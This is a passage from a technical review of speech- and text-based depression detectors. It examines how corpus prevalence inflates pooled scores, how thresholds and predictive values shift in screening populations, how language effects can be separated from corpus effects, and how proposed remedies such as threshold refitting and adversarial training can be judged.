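Recruitment also determines what share of a corpus's participants are depressed. In the five corpora that Polak and colleagues combined in October 2026, this share ranges from 11% to 52%. When researchers pool small corpora to get more data, a model that can tell which corpus a recording comes from can give high scores to everyone from the corpus with the highest share of depressed participants. It will then rank participants better than chance without detecting any sign of depression. A participant-disjoint split doesn't prevent this, because every corpus still supplies people to both the training and the test data.

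### A predictor that knows only the corpus

Polak and colleagues derived a formula for how well this shortcut could work. It gives the AUROC of an imaginary predictor that ignores the speech and gives each person a score equal to the prevalence in their corpus. Corpus k has nₖ participants, of whom a share pₖ are depressed. It therefore has Pₖ = nₖpₖ depressed and Nₖ = nₖ(1 − pₖ) non-depressed participants. P and N are the totals over all corpora. Then

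corpus-only AUC = (2 × W + T) / (2 × P × N)

where W is the sum of Pⱼ × Nₖ over all pairs of corpora with pⱼ > pₖ, and T is the same sum over pairs with pⱼ = pₖ, including each corpus paired with itself. W counts the pairs of people in which the depressed person comes from the corpus with the higher prevalence, so the predictor ranks them correctly. T counts the ties, each worth half a correct ranking.

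| Corpus | Depressed | Not depressed | Prevalence | Correct pairs | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, reading | 58 | 54 | 52% | 58 × 386 = 22,388 | 58 × 54 = 3,132 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 41 | 100 | 29% | 41 × 286 = 11,726 | 41 × 100 = 4,100 |
| EATD | 30 | 132 | 19% | 30 × 154 = 4,620 | 30 × 132 = 3,960 |
| MPDD, elderly | 11 | 76 | 13% | 11 × 78 = 858 | 11 × 76 = 836 |
| MPDD, young | 10 | 78 | 11% | 0 | 10 × 78 = 780 |
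| Total | 150 | 440 | 25% | 39,592 | 12,808 |

In the first row, 386 is the number of non-depressed people in the other four corpora, all of which have a lower prevalence. The result is

(2 × 39,592 + 12,808) / (2 × 150 × 440) = 91,992 / 132,000 = 0.697

More than half of the correct pairs involve a depressed speaker from ANDROIDS. The calculation uses only the class sizes, so a reader can do it for any paper that reports them.

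With two corpora, the corpus-only AUC equals the balanced accuracy of labeling everyone in the higher-prevalence corpus depressed and everyone in the other non-depressed. If all corpora have the same prevalence, the AUC is 0.5. Alghowinem and colleagues pooled three corpora, each with equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed people, so predicting depression from corpus identity alone can't explain why their detector recovered to 79% after pooling.

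### Whether speech models use the shortcut

A model can use the shortcut only if it can recognise the corpus. Polak and colleagues trained logistic regressions on each of six sets of features to do this, and these reached the 97.5% to 99.8% accuracy mentioned earlier. Always guessing the largest corpus would be right 27.5% of the time. The corpora differ in language, task and recording conditions, so a model has many ways to tell them apart.

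They then trained depression classifiers on the same features and tested them in two ways. In the pooled test, they split all 590 speakers into five folds. In the corpus-held-out test, they trained on four corpora and tested on the fifth, repeating this for each corpus.

| Features | AUROC, corpus held out | AUROC, pooled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 0.434 | 0.725 | 0.291 |
| mHuBERT-147 | 0.461 | 0.681 | 0.220 |
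| WavLM-Base+ | 0.472 | 0.680 | 0.209 |
| WavLM-Base | 0.467 | 0.675 | 0.208 |
| HuBERT | 0.456 | 0.665 | 0.208 |
| eGeMAPS | 0.475 | 0.629 | 0.154 |

Five of the six pooled scores are below 0.697, so the predictor that uses no speech would have beaten them, even though they look like modest success. None of the classifiers did better than chance on a new corpus. XLS-R had the best pooled score and the worst score on held-out corpora.

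The gap alone doesn't prove that the classifiers used prevalence, since a new corpus is harder for many other reasons. To isolate the effect of prevalence, Polak and colleagues shuffled the depression labels within each corpus 200 times. This removes any link between a person's speech and their label but leaves each corpus's prevalence unchanged. If prevalence played no part, the gap between the two tests should disappear.

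| Corpora pooled | Speakers | Corpus-only AUC | Gap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Chinese corpora | 337 | 0.567 | 0.003 |
| The same and DAIC-WOZ | 478 | 0.621 | 0.023 |
| All five | 590 | 0.697 | 0.060 |

The remaining gap, averaged over four speech encoders, grows with the corpus-only AUC, as the explanation predicts. But three values would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and Polak and colleagues are right not to fit a curve to them. The gap is also smaller than it would be for a classifier that fully exploited prevalence, which would have a gap of nearly 0.2 on all five corpora if shuffling brings the held-out AUROC to about 0.5. Much of what the classifiers learned was probably the random labels of individual speakers.

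In another experiment, Polak and colleagues removed people until every corpus had a prevalence of about 0.19, which lowered the corpus-only AUC to 0.501. As a control, they removed the same number of people but kept the original prevalences.

| Data | Speakers | Gap, eGeMAPS | Gap, WavLM-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| All speakers | 590 | 0.113 | 0.206 |
| Fewer speakers, original prevalences | 455 | 0.102 | 0.209 |
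| Fewer speakers, equal prevalences | 454 | −0.032 | 0.023 |

Equalising prevalence removed most or all of the gap, and the loss of speakers itself made almost no difference. The 95% intervals for the equalised gaps are wide, from −0.106 to 0.042 for eGeMAPS and from −0.067 to 0.115 for WavLM-Base, so a moderate gap could remain.

This experiment suggests a much larger effect than the shuffling did, and part of the difference may come from which speakers were dropped. The researchers must have dropped about 45 of the 58 depressed speakers in ANDROIDS to lower its prevalence to 0.19. These are diagnosed patients whom other detectors separate from healthy controls fairly easily, so losing them could lower the pooled score for a reason unrelated to corpus identity. The control doesn't rule this out, because it kept the patients in their original proportion. Repeating the experiment with labels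 shuffled within each corpus would separate the two effects.

Polak and colleagues don't recommend discarding speakers in practice. They also tried keeping every speaker and weighting the training data to imitate equal prevalences. This roughly halved the gap for eGeMAPS, to 0.052, but hardly changed it for WavLM-Base, where it was 0.194.

### Why one figure cannot be subtracted from the other

Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting 0.697 from XLS-R's 0.725 and concluding that only 0.028 comes from real signs of depression. Two classifiers could both have an AUROC of 0.697 for different reasons. One might use only the identity of the corpus, while the other can't tell the corpora apart but detects depression moderately well in all of them. Subtraction gives zero for both, although only the second would be useful in a clinic.

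A classifier that detects depression can also score above 0.697. The corpus-only predictor gets 13,600 of the 66,000 pairs wrong because the depressed person comes from the corpus with the lower prevalence, and such a classifier can get those right. The corpus-only AUC measures how much information the corpus carries about the label, not how much of that information a given classifier uses.

The gap between the pooled and held-out tests can't be used to measure the shortcut either, because some of the gap may come from a change in weighting. In the pooled test, Polak and colleagues weighted the two classes equally over the whole dataset. In the held-out test, they also gave every training corpus equal weight.

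The pooled classifier's AUROC within each corpus is more informative. Only 12,808 of the 66,000 pairs (19%) compare two people from the same corpus, so the pooled AUROC mostly measures comparisons that no clinic would make. Within one corpus, prevalence is constant, so the shortcut can't help rank people. Polak and colleagues don't report the within-corpus AUROCs, but anyone with the stored predictions can calculate them.

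The study is also limited to simple classifiers on fixed encoders, and fine-tuned models may behave differently. English and Italian each have only one corpus, so the effects of language and corpus are hard to separate. The two MPDD corpora include only 21 depressed people in total.

### The same shortcut in hospitals and mixed test sets

Research on chest X-rays offers stronger evidence that models learn prevalence, because the datasets are far larger. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A neural network trained on both hospitals' images reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH and 0.815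 on images from a third source in Indiana.

They then built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column below comes from the corpus-only formula.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUROC from hospital alone | Network, pooled test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
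| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospitals' prevalences diverged, the pooled score rose by much more than chance would explain, and the Indiana score tended to fall. The fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the intervals overlap. Even so, a higher pooled score clearly did not mean a better network.

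The groups can also be sites within a single project. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (Sifat, Akter and colleagues, 2026) examines a dataset of people walking on pressure-sensitive mats. One site had 49 people with Parkinson's disease and no controls, another had 49 controls and no patients, and a third had 16 patients and 19 controls. A classifier given only the site had an AUROC of 0.955, while one given 159 gait measurements had 0.882. Within the third site, the gait classifier's AUROC was 0.668, with an interval that included chance. Sifat and colleagues recommend that multisite studies always report how well the site alone predicts the diagnosis.

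The same calculation would show how well the recording centre predicts depression in ANDROIDS, but its researchers have not published the counts for each centre. In E-DAIC, the type of interview barely predicts depression. By questionnaire score, the participant is depressed in 57 of the 189 interviews with a human operator and 29 of the 86 without one, so interview type alone gives an AUROC of only 0.52.

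The problem can also arise when researchers train on one corpus but test on several combined. In *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*, Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025) trained models on DAIC-WOZ and tested them on a combined set of 44 other DAIC-WOZ participants, 13 of them depressed, and 50 Swiss patients with multiple sclerosis, four of them depressed. Their best model without feature selection had a balanced accuracy of 66%, which they took as moderate generalisation to the patients. Labelling every DAIC-WOZ participant depressed and every patient not depressed would give 68%.

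The model could not have learned that rule, since its training data contained no patients, and Gonzalez-Machorro and colleagues rescaled the features within each dataset. After feature selection, another model reached 74%. But any tendency to give the patients lower scores would have raised the combined result, and 13 of the 17 depressed people came from the corpus used for training. We can therefore learn little from the combined score about how well the models detect depression in the patients. Separate results for the two groups would be clearer, although four depressed patients are too few for a firm conclusion.

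A model can fail to transfer even when prevalence is equal across corpora. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with three medical centres, each with 100 positive and 100 negative examinations, so knowing the centre doesn't help predict the label. Accuracy still fell from 93.0% when the folds mixed the centres to 76.7% when the test centre was left out of training. A corpus-only AUC of 0.5 therefore rules out the class-balance shortcut but not other shortcuts.

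### A threshold set at another prevalence

A clinic that uses a detector has one population, so corpus identity can no longer help to rank people. Prevalence still matters for the threshold. Suppose the detector's probabilities are accurate at the training prevalence π, and the prevalence in the new population is π′. If depressed people speak the same way in both places, and so do non-depressed people, then

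new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

where the odds are the probability of depression divided by the probability of no depression.

In CMDC, a third of the participants are depressed. Ishikawa and Duke quote a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate of 5.7% for adults in general. The formula multiplies the odds by 0.12, so an adult whom a CMDC detector scores at 0.50 has a probability of about 0.11 of being depressed. An adult would need a score of 0.89 for the true probability to be 0.50.

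Raising the threshold to 0.89 would minimise the number of errors, but a screening programme may not want that. Keeping it at 0.50 means treating a missed case as about eight times as bad as a false alarm. Some programmes might accept that trade-off, but they should choose it deliberately rather than inherit it from the class balance of a research corpus.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) measured these effects on 30 medical image tasks. The researchers trained a network for each task and tested it on sets in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. Thresholds tuned on balanced data did not transfer to imbalanced data, and F1 changed by as much as 0.46, while AUROC stayed reliable. Recalibrating the probabilities with an estimate of the new prevalence reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions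 by 25%, without new labelled images. Of 53 publications that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

The correction assumes that only prevalence has changed, and comparing recall across corpora tests that assumption. If depressed people speak as before and the threshold stays the same, a detector should flag the same share of them, however many there are. Xia's detector had an F1 of about 0.95 on CMDC, which requires a recall of at least 0.90. If only prevalence had changed, it would have flagged about nine in ten of the depressed people in MODMA and PDCH. It flagged none in PDCH and probably none in MODMA, so something about the interviews or the speakers must have changed as well.

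Prevalence is a more plausible cause when the detector is weak. Sadeghi and colleagues also trained classifiers on faces from E-DAIC and tested them on their German participants. One had an AUROC of 1.00 but a macro-F1 of 0.33, the score for giving everyone the same label when the classes are equal. The test set had at most 13 people, so the perfect ranking may be luck. They attribute the single label to the low probabilities of depression the classifier learned from a corpus with few depressed people. By the official labels, 22% of the training participants were depressed, compared with half of the German participants. A weak classifier gives most people a probability close to the training prevalence, so nearly everyone can end up below 0.50. By the formula above, the right threshold for the German participants would have been about 0.22.

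### What a flag means in a screening programme

Someone flagged by a detector will want to know how likely it is that they are depressed. This is the positive predictive value, another name for precision. With sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence π,

positive predictive value = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

The positive predictive value of Ishikawa and Duke's combined detector would drop from 61% at E-DAIC's 31% prevalence to 17% at the 5.7% that WHO gives for adults, even if sensitivity (54/86) and specificity (155/189) stayed the same. The table shows what that would mean for 10,000 adults.

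| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 358 | 212 | 570 |
| Not depressed | 1,696 | 7,734 | 9,430 |
| Total | 2,054 | 7,946 | 10,000 |

Only 358 of the 2,054 people flagged would be depressed. With the older estimate of 5% in WHO's *Depression*, the predictive value would be 16%. A flag still triples a person's probability of depression, and the absence of one halves it, to 2.7%. But the programme would flag a fifth of all adults and miss 212 of the 570 who are depressed.

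The usual scores don't show this. Accuracy would rise from 0.76 to 0.81, because most adults are not depressed and the detector is better at recognising those who aren't. Macro-F1 would fall from 0.72 to 0.58, even though the detector would distinguish the two classes as well as before.

Tests on much larger samples give similar figures. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) applied a commercial model to 671 calls between health plan members and case managers, after removing the part of each call in which the manager read out the PHQ-9. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) tested another commercial tool on more than 14,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The last two columns come from the formula above.

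| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged people who are depressed, study sample | The same, at 5.7% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-DAIC detector (Ishikawa and Duke) | 0.63 | 0.82 | 61% | 17% |
| Health plan calls (Karlin and colleagues) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 77% | 13% |
| Voice tool (Mazur and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.74 | – | 14% |
| PHQ-8 of 10 or more | 0.88 | 0.88 | – | 31% |
| Imaginary near-ceiling detector | 0.95 | 0.95 | – | 53% |

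The health plan model looks best in its own sample and worst among adults in general. In its own sample, 379 of the 671 people (56%) scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, mainly because most of the calls came from a mental health service. According to Mazur and colleagues, the voice tool also returned an uncertain result for 20% of people. Those people would need another assessment too.

At this prevalence, the PHQ-8 would also produce more false alarms than correct flags, though proportionally fewer than the speech models. Even a detector that kept 95% sensitivity and specificity outside its own corpus would be wrong about nearly half of the people it flagged.

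These projections assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the general population, which is unlikely. Most adults have few symptoms, so specificity could rise, but depressed people outside clinics may have milder symptoms and be easier to miss. Karlin and colleagues report the same sensitivity and specificity, both 0.72, for the 110 calls that did not come from the mental health service. But they report these values, and the same AUROC of 0.81, for all eleven subgroups of the test data, even though another measure of agreement varies from 0.44 to 0.61 across them. The subgroup figures may therefore repeat the overall result.

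WHO's estimate of 5.7% covers adults with a depressive disorder, whereas the E-DAIC detector predicts a score on the PHQ-8 questionnaire. More than 5.7% of adults would probably score 10 or more, so more than 17% of the people the detector flagged would have a score that high. Some of those high scorers would have symptoms but no disorder.

A flag therefore justifies a proper assessment, not a diagnosis. At the rates in the table of 10,000 adults, clinicians would have to interview nearly six flagged people for each depressed person they found. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening adults for depression only where systems exist for accurate diagnosis, effective treatment and follow-up, according to Medical Economics (2025). Without the interviews, about 1,700 of every 10,000 adults would wrongly believe they might be depressed. Some of the 212 depressed adults the detector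 missed might also take the result as a reason not to seek help.

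## Separate the effect of language from the effect of the corpus

Many published transfer tests, including those of Daly and Olukoya's Italian detector, change the language along with the corpus. The distinction matters because a better encoder or a translation might overcome a language barrier but would not remove a shortcut learned from the source corpus.

### Text in a language the encoder never learned

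A text encoder learns to represent text as vectors by training on particular languages. According to Ishikawa and Duke, Xia's CMDC detector uses a Chinese encoder, ERNIE 3.0, and the text branch of the ANDROIDS detector uses an Italian encoder trained to recognise sentiment. Such an encoder still returns a vector for text in another language, but the vector has little to do with the text's meaning, so the classifier applies its weights to nearly arbitrary numbers.

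An Italian vocabulary contains few or no Chinese characters, and encoders of this type usually replace a character they lack with an "unknown" marker. Answers about insomnia and about a holiday could then look much the same to the encoder except for their length and punctuation. That would explain why the ANDROIDS text branch gave everyone in CMDC and MODMA the same label. It might also explain the reversed ranking on CMDC, if patients and controls gave answers of different lengths. Counting the characters in each transcript would show whether they did.

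An encoder built for a different language than the speakers' does less damage if researchers retrain the classifier on the speakers' language. Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, used recordings from one project's sites in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam. Participants talked about something they were looking forward to and filled in the PHQ-8. For each language, the researchers trained separate classifiers on vectors from seven language models. With classes balanced by severity only, balanced accuracy averaged 62% in English, 68% in Spanish and 61% in Dutch. They write that models generally did better in English, but these averages don't support that. The best single result, 76%, came from Spanish transcripts and GPT-2, which they list as an English model, so an English encoder's vectors can still be useful for Spanish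 if the classifier is trained on Spanish examples.

### Pitch that belongs to the word

In Mandarin, the pitch of a syllable is part of the word. *Enhancing lexical tone learning for second language speakers* gives the standard example: "ma" means "mother" with a high, level pitch, "hemp" with a rising pitch, "horse" with a dip and "to scold" with a fall. English speakers use pitch movement mainly for emphasis and mood, and a flat voice is one of the best-known signs of depression. As a rough approximation,

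variation in pitch = variation required by the words + variation from mood and emphasis

If the first term is large and similar for everyone, a detector trained on English will score all Mandarin speakers as lively and classify them as "not depressed". If the term also varies between speakers, the detector will rank them less accurately.

The two terms are not fully separate, either. *Emotional tones of voice affect the acoustics and perception of Mandarin tones* found that angry speech had the highest average pitch and neutral speech the lowest, but the order of fearful, happy and sad speech depended on the syllable's tone.

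Speech encoders pretrained on English retain some information about lexical tone. In *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language*, Shen, Watkins and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to recognise Mandarin tones from the vectors of wav2vec 2.0 models. Every layer of the English and French models gave better results than the pitch contour, but accuracy dropped sharply in their final layers, much more than in models pretrained on tonal languages. When applied to Mandarin, a depression classifier trained on English therefore receives information about tone that it has never learned to interpret, and the amount depends on the layer.

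Distance between languages can matter in the related task of detecting emphasis in speech. *Do Speech Emphasis Models Generalize across Languages and Emotions?* (2026) reports that emphasis detectors transferred almost without loss from one Romance language to another, but did much worse between Chinese and Romance or Germanic languages. Even when trained on Chinese, they did worse on it than on most other languages, partly because annotators agreed less about where the emphasis was.

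### Change the corpus and keep the language

To isolate the effect of language, a researcher needs to test the detector on another corpus in the same language, and on one in a different language whose task, labels and recording conditions are as close as possible to the original's. If the score drops as much in the first test as in the second, language may have added little. Xia's detector failed when moved between Chinese corpora, so a detector can fail without any change of language.

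*Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (Menne, Dörr and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison, with both datasets in German. At clinics in Aachen and Oldenburg, people with and without major depression heard the same recorded instructions and told one positive and one negative personal story. Both clinics diagnosed by the DSM-5 and recorded in a quiet room, though on different tablets. In earlier work on the 96 Aachen participants, a speech model had reached an AUROC of 0.93. When the researchers trained on Aachen and tested on 39 people in Oldenburg, the best speech model reached 0.63, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.75. A model given only age, sex and years of education reached 0.67.

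Part of this drop probably comes from the choice of participants, since the Oldenburg patients were older and had milder symptoms. The score may also understate the model's ranking ability. It equals the average of sensitivity (0.95) and specificity (0.32), which suggests that the decision tree produced only yes-or-no predictions. But the score fell from 0.93 to near chance even though the language, instructions and diagnostic criteria were the same.

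Some features reversed direction between the clinics. Shimmer, a measure of small irregularities in loudness, averaged 12.7 in Aachen controls and 14.7 in patients during the negative story. In Oldenburg, it averaged 16.9 in controls and 14.7 in patients. Menne and colleagues attribute this to recording conditions, but a different tablet should have shifted both groups, and the patients' average was the same at both clinics. The tablet could fully explain the pattern only if the milder depression in Oldenburg happened to cancel the tablet's effect on the patients.

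*Cross-Lingual Alzheimer’s Disease Speech Detection* reports that a classifier trained on English had an AUROC of 0.510 on Chinese recordings, and it challenges the usual assumption that features relate to the disease in the same direction in both languages. But the German results show that features can reverse between two clinics in the same language, so a reversal between English and Chinese may not be caused by language.

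### From English to Mandarin and back

*Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, by Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues, reports the most detailed cross-language experiment on depression. They trained classifiers on E-DAIC, MODMA or both, and tested them on 23 English and 10 Mandarin speakers held out from training. The classifiers' input vectors came from two versions of WavLM, Base-Plus and Large, both pretrained on 94,000 hours of English. The table gives the F1 for the depressed class, computed over three-second clips, for two linear classifiers, logistic regression (LR) and a support vector machine (SVM).

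| Training → test | LR, Base-Plus | LR, Large | SVM, Base-Plus | SVM, Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → English | 0.638 | 0.644 | 0.659 | 0.679 |
| Mandarin → English | 0.408 | 0.521 | 0.420 | 0.475 |
| Both → English | 0.567 | 0.597 | 0.596 | 0.620 |
| Mandarin → Mandarin | 0.463 | 0.398 | 0.476 | 0.382 |
| English → Mandarin | 0.213 | 0.121 | 0.236 | 0.060 |
| Both → Mandarin | 0.467 | 0.299 | 0.486 | 0.285 |

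When trained on English and tested on Mandarin, both linear classifiers labelled all ten speakers "not depressed", whichever encoder they used. The account of tone predicts this, but a shift in recording conditions could have had the same effect. A recurrent network with the Large encoder had a much higher F1, 0.714, but it flagged nine of the ten people as depressed, including four of the five healthy ones.

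The ten Mandarin speakers also seem to have been hard to classify. Classifiers trained on other MODMA speakers had AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.64 on them. When the researchers held out each of the 52 MODMA speakers in turn, the AUROC was about 0.70 for both linear classifiers. The English-to-Mandarin result therefore combines a change of language, a change of corpus and a test set that happened to be hard.

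Pattanayak and colleagues conclude that a larger encoder hurts transfer between languages, perhaps because it has specialised more in English. But in their table, Large beats Base-Plus in every test on English, even when the training data is Mandarin, and loses in every test on Mandarin, even when the training data is also Mandarin. Which encoder does better therefore depends on the test set, not on whether the language changes between training and testing. With all 52 Mandarin speakers, the linear classifiers' AUROCs were almost the same for both encoders, although F1 was still lower with Large.

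The paper calls the difference statistically robust because the confidence intervals don't overlap. For one network trained on both languages and tested on Mandarin, the interval is 0.462 to 0.513 with Base-Plus and 0.184 to 0.236 with Large. Ten speakers can't give intervals this narrow, so the bootstrap must have resampled the 2,394 clips as if each came from a different person.

The researchers also tried contrastive alignment, which trains a network to place clips with the same label close together, whether they are in English or Mandarin, and clips with different labels further apart. When each of the 52 speakers was held out in turn, it raised the F1 per speaker from 0.622 to 0.640. These scores most likely mean the network found 16 of the 23 depressed speakers instead of 14, but gave 11 false alarms instead of 8. The SVM, with an F1 of 0.762, found 16 with 3 false alarms.

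Alignment training, which was meant to make the English and Mandarin vectors similar, made them only slightly more so. A classifier could tell them apart with 89.2% accuracy before training and 84.0% after, compared with 71.6% for always answering "English". These accuracies can't separate the effect of language from that of corpus, because all the English came from E-DAIC and all the Mandarin from MODMA. After Mandarin data was added to training, the linear classifiers found three of the five depressed speakers, but for the same reason, this improvement may come from exposure to MODMA's questions and recordings.

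### From English to German

Gonzalez-Machorro and colleagues report results that seem more hopeful. They scored their DAIC-WOZ models first on 44 English speakers, then on a combined set that added Swiss patients with multiple sclerosis. The patients spoke German, describing the day's weather and a memory prompted by the word "grass". A model based on three emotional dimensions (arousal, valence and dominance) had a balanced accuracy of 73% on the English speakers and 64% on the combined set. A second model, which used only valence after feature selection, scored 79% and 74%.

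These losses look modest, but no score covers the German speakers alone. The English and combined counts can be reconstructed from the published recalls and precisions. If the same trained model produced both results, subtracting the English counts from the combined ones gives the German counts.

| Model and group | English | English and German | German, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dimensions: depressed people found | 11 of 13 | 11 of 17 | 0 of 4 |
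| Three dimensions: others correctly cleared | 19 of 31 | 49 of 77 | 30 of 46 |
| Valence only: depressed people found | 13 of 13 | 13 of 17 | 0 of 4 |
| Valence only: others correctly cleared | 18 of 31 | 55 of 77 | 37 of 46 |

On this reading, neither model found any of the depressed German speakers, and the combined score held up because most of the depressed people were English speakers from the source corpus. This assumes that each model was the same in both tests, which may be wrong. For two other feature sets, the same subtraction gives five and seven depressed German speakers found when there were only four, so those models must have differed between the tests. Also, a detector that finds half of depressed people would still miss all four by chance one time in sixteen.

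The experiment is therefore poor evidence that English detectors work on German, and it can't show that they work better on German than on Mandarin. The two studies also differ in method, because Gonzalez-Machorro and colleagues rescaled the features within each dataset. This removes a constant shift like the one that may have put every Mandarin speaker on the same side of the threshold. They acknowledge they can't tell how much of the loss in performance comes from language, recording conditions or multiple sclerosis. Some of the depressed patients were also taking antidepressants.

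### Distant languages and mixed training

*Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that detectors transfer between European languages but fail between tonal and non-tonal ones. It cites a model trained on English that was 48.72% accurate on Mandarin, but the corpus presumably changed along with the language. It also cites a design with an F1 of 81% on the Chinese EATD and 67% on the English DAIC-WOZ, but this comparison doesn't test whether a trained model transfers. For European languages, it cites severity predictions across German, Hungarian and Italian with typical errors of 5 to 10 points, which are hard to judge without the error from predicting the average for everyone.

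In their own experiment, they took a design developed on Italian speech and retrained it on MODMA, where its F1 reached 89.6%. They call this cross-linguistic generalisability, but it shows only that the design can learn from Mandarin. A clinic can't infer from it that a detector trained on Italian speakers would work on Chinese patients. However, the clearest success in Ishikawa and Duke's transfer tests was from Italian speech (ANDROIDS) to Mandarin speech (CMDC), so a tonal language is not an absolute barrier to transfer, whatever the detector relied on.

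Some researchers train on several languages at once. *M3L* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined the English corpus DAIC-WOZ with the Chinese corpus EATD, using encoders pretrained on many languages. Adding the English data raised the best F1 on EATD from 0.83 to 0.87, and further training on EATD raised it to 0.91. The paper didn't compare this with adding the same amount of Chinese data, so the gain may come from more examples rather than from a second language. Both test corpora also supplied training data, so the scores don't show how the model would do on a new corpus.

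Multilingual pretraining alone doesn't solve the problem. In Polak and colleagues' experiments, neither multilingual encoder, XLS-R or mHuBERT-147, did better than chance on held-out corpora, even though the training data for three of the five held-out corpora included two others in the same language.

### One corpus per language

Polak and colleagues call language and corpus "partially aliased" because English and Italian each have only one corpus in their data. Their results still show that the corpora differ in more than language. A model that recognised only the language, and guessed the largest Chinese corpus for every Chinese speaker, would identify the right corpus for 415 of the 590 people (70%), whereas their classifiers were at least 97.5% accurate.

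Measuring how much language adds to those other differences is harder. Xia's detector ranked people about as badly in Chinese corpora as in English and Italian ones. This is weak evidence that language made no difference, because when a change of corpus alone brings a detector close to chance, a change of language can't make it much worse. A fair estimate needs a detector that still works on a second corpus in its own language.

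The recordings from London, Barcelona and Amsterdam come closer to the right design because they share a prompt and a questionnaire. Cummins, Dineley and colleagues (2023) looked for vocal signs of depression that hold across the same three languages in *Multilingual markers of depression in remotely collected speech samples*. Tao, Li and colleagues cite them for a link between slower speech and more severe depression in all three. Perez-Toro and colleagues trained models on each language and on all three together, but did not train on one language and test on another. That experiment would remove many of the differences between existing corpora, though each language would still come from a different city and clinic.

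Bilingual speakers would allow a stricter test. If each person answered the same questions in both languages on the same day, the diagnosis, room, microphone and voice would stay the same. Researchers could train a detector on some participants in one language and test it on the others in both. Any consistent difference between the two scores would come from the language, or from how well the participants spoke each one.

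## Judge the proposed remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to make a detector work outside the corpus it was trained on, and their papers usually report better scores. Those scores show that a remedy works across corpora only if they come from a corpus that was not used for training or tuning, which includes choosing the threshold, the settings or the best of several models. A remedy that raises the score only on other participants from the training corpus may just have made the detector better at using that corpus's shortcuts.

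### Refitting the threshold

The cheapest remedy leaves the model alone and moves its threshold. A researcher labels some participants from the new corpus, finds the threshold that best separates them, and applies it to everyone else. The ranking stays the same, so the AUROC limits what this can achieve. If the scores of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, then

best balanced accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

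where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROCs below are those that Ishikawa and Duke measured.

| Detector | Participants | AUROC | Balanced accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia's CMDC text detector | CMDC | 0.980 | 0.93 |
| Untrained language model | E-DAIC | 0.825 | 0.75 |
| ANDROIDS audio branch | CMDC | 0.768 | 0.70 |
| Xia's CMDC text detector | MODMA | 0.672 | 0.62 |
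| Xia's CMDC text detector | E-DAIC | 0.579 | 0.56 |
| Xia's CMDC text detector | PDCH, score of 17 or more | 0.442 | 0.50 |

On MODMA, Xia's detector gave everyone the same label, so its balanced accuracy was 0.50. The best possible threshold would add about 12 points, a useful gain that would still leave the detector far below its score on CMDC. On PDCH, changing the threshold would not help, because the AUROC is below 0.5 and no threshold would do better than giving everyone the same label.

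A handful of labelled participants may be too few to tell which of these cases applies. With 10 depressed and 10 non-depressed people, an AUROC of 0.672 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.43 to 0.91 under the Hanley–McNeil formula. The researcher also has to leave these 20 people out of the final test, and Ishikawa and Duke had only 36 MODMA participants.

For the untrained language model, the best threshold on E-DAIC fell between 0.13 and 0.17 in every fold. That narrow range doesn't show how much a threshold based on 20 people would vary, because each fold used 274 labelled people to set the threshold, and any two folds had 273 of them in common.

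### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to remove unwanted information from an encoder's vectors. One classifier predicts depression from a recording's vector, and a second, the discriminator, predicts from the same vector which "domain" the recording came from, such as a corpus, a hospital or a person. Training improves the discriminator while changing the encoder so that the discriminator fails.

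A gradient reversal layer makes it possible to do both at once. Training normally moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. This layer sits between the encoder and the discriminator, and it reverses the sign of the discriminator's correction before the correction reaches the encoder. For encoder weights θ, each training step is

θ ← θ − η × (∂L_dep/∂θ − λ × ∂L_dom/∂θ)

where L_dep is the error in predicting depression, L_dom is the error in recognising the domain, η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the reversal. The first term makes depression easier to predict from the vector, and the second makes the domain harder to recognise.

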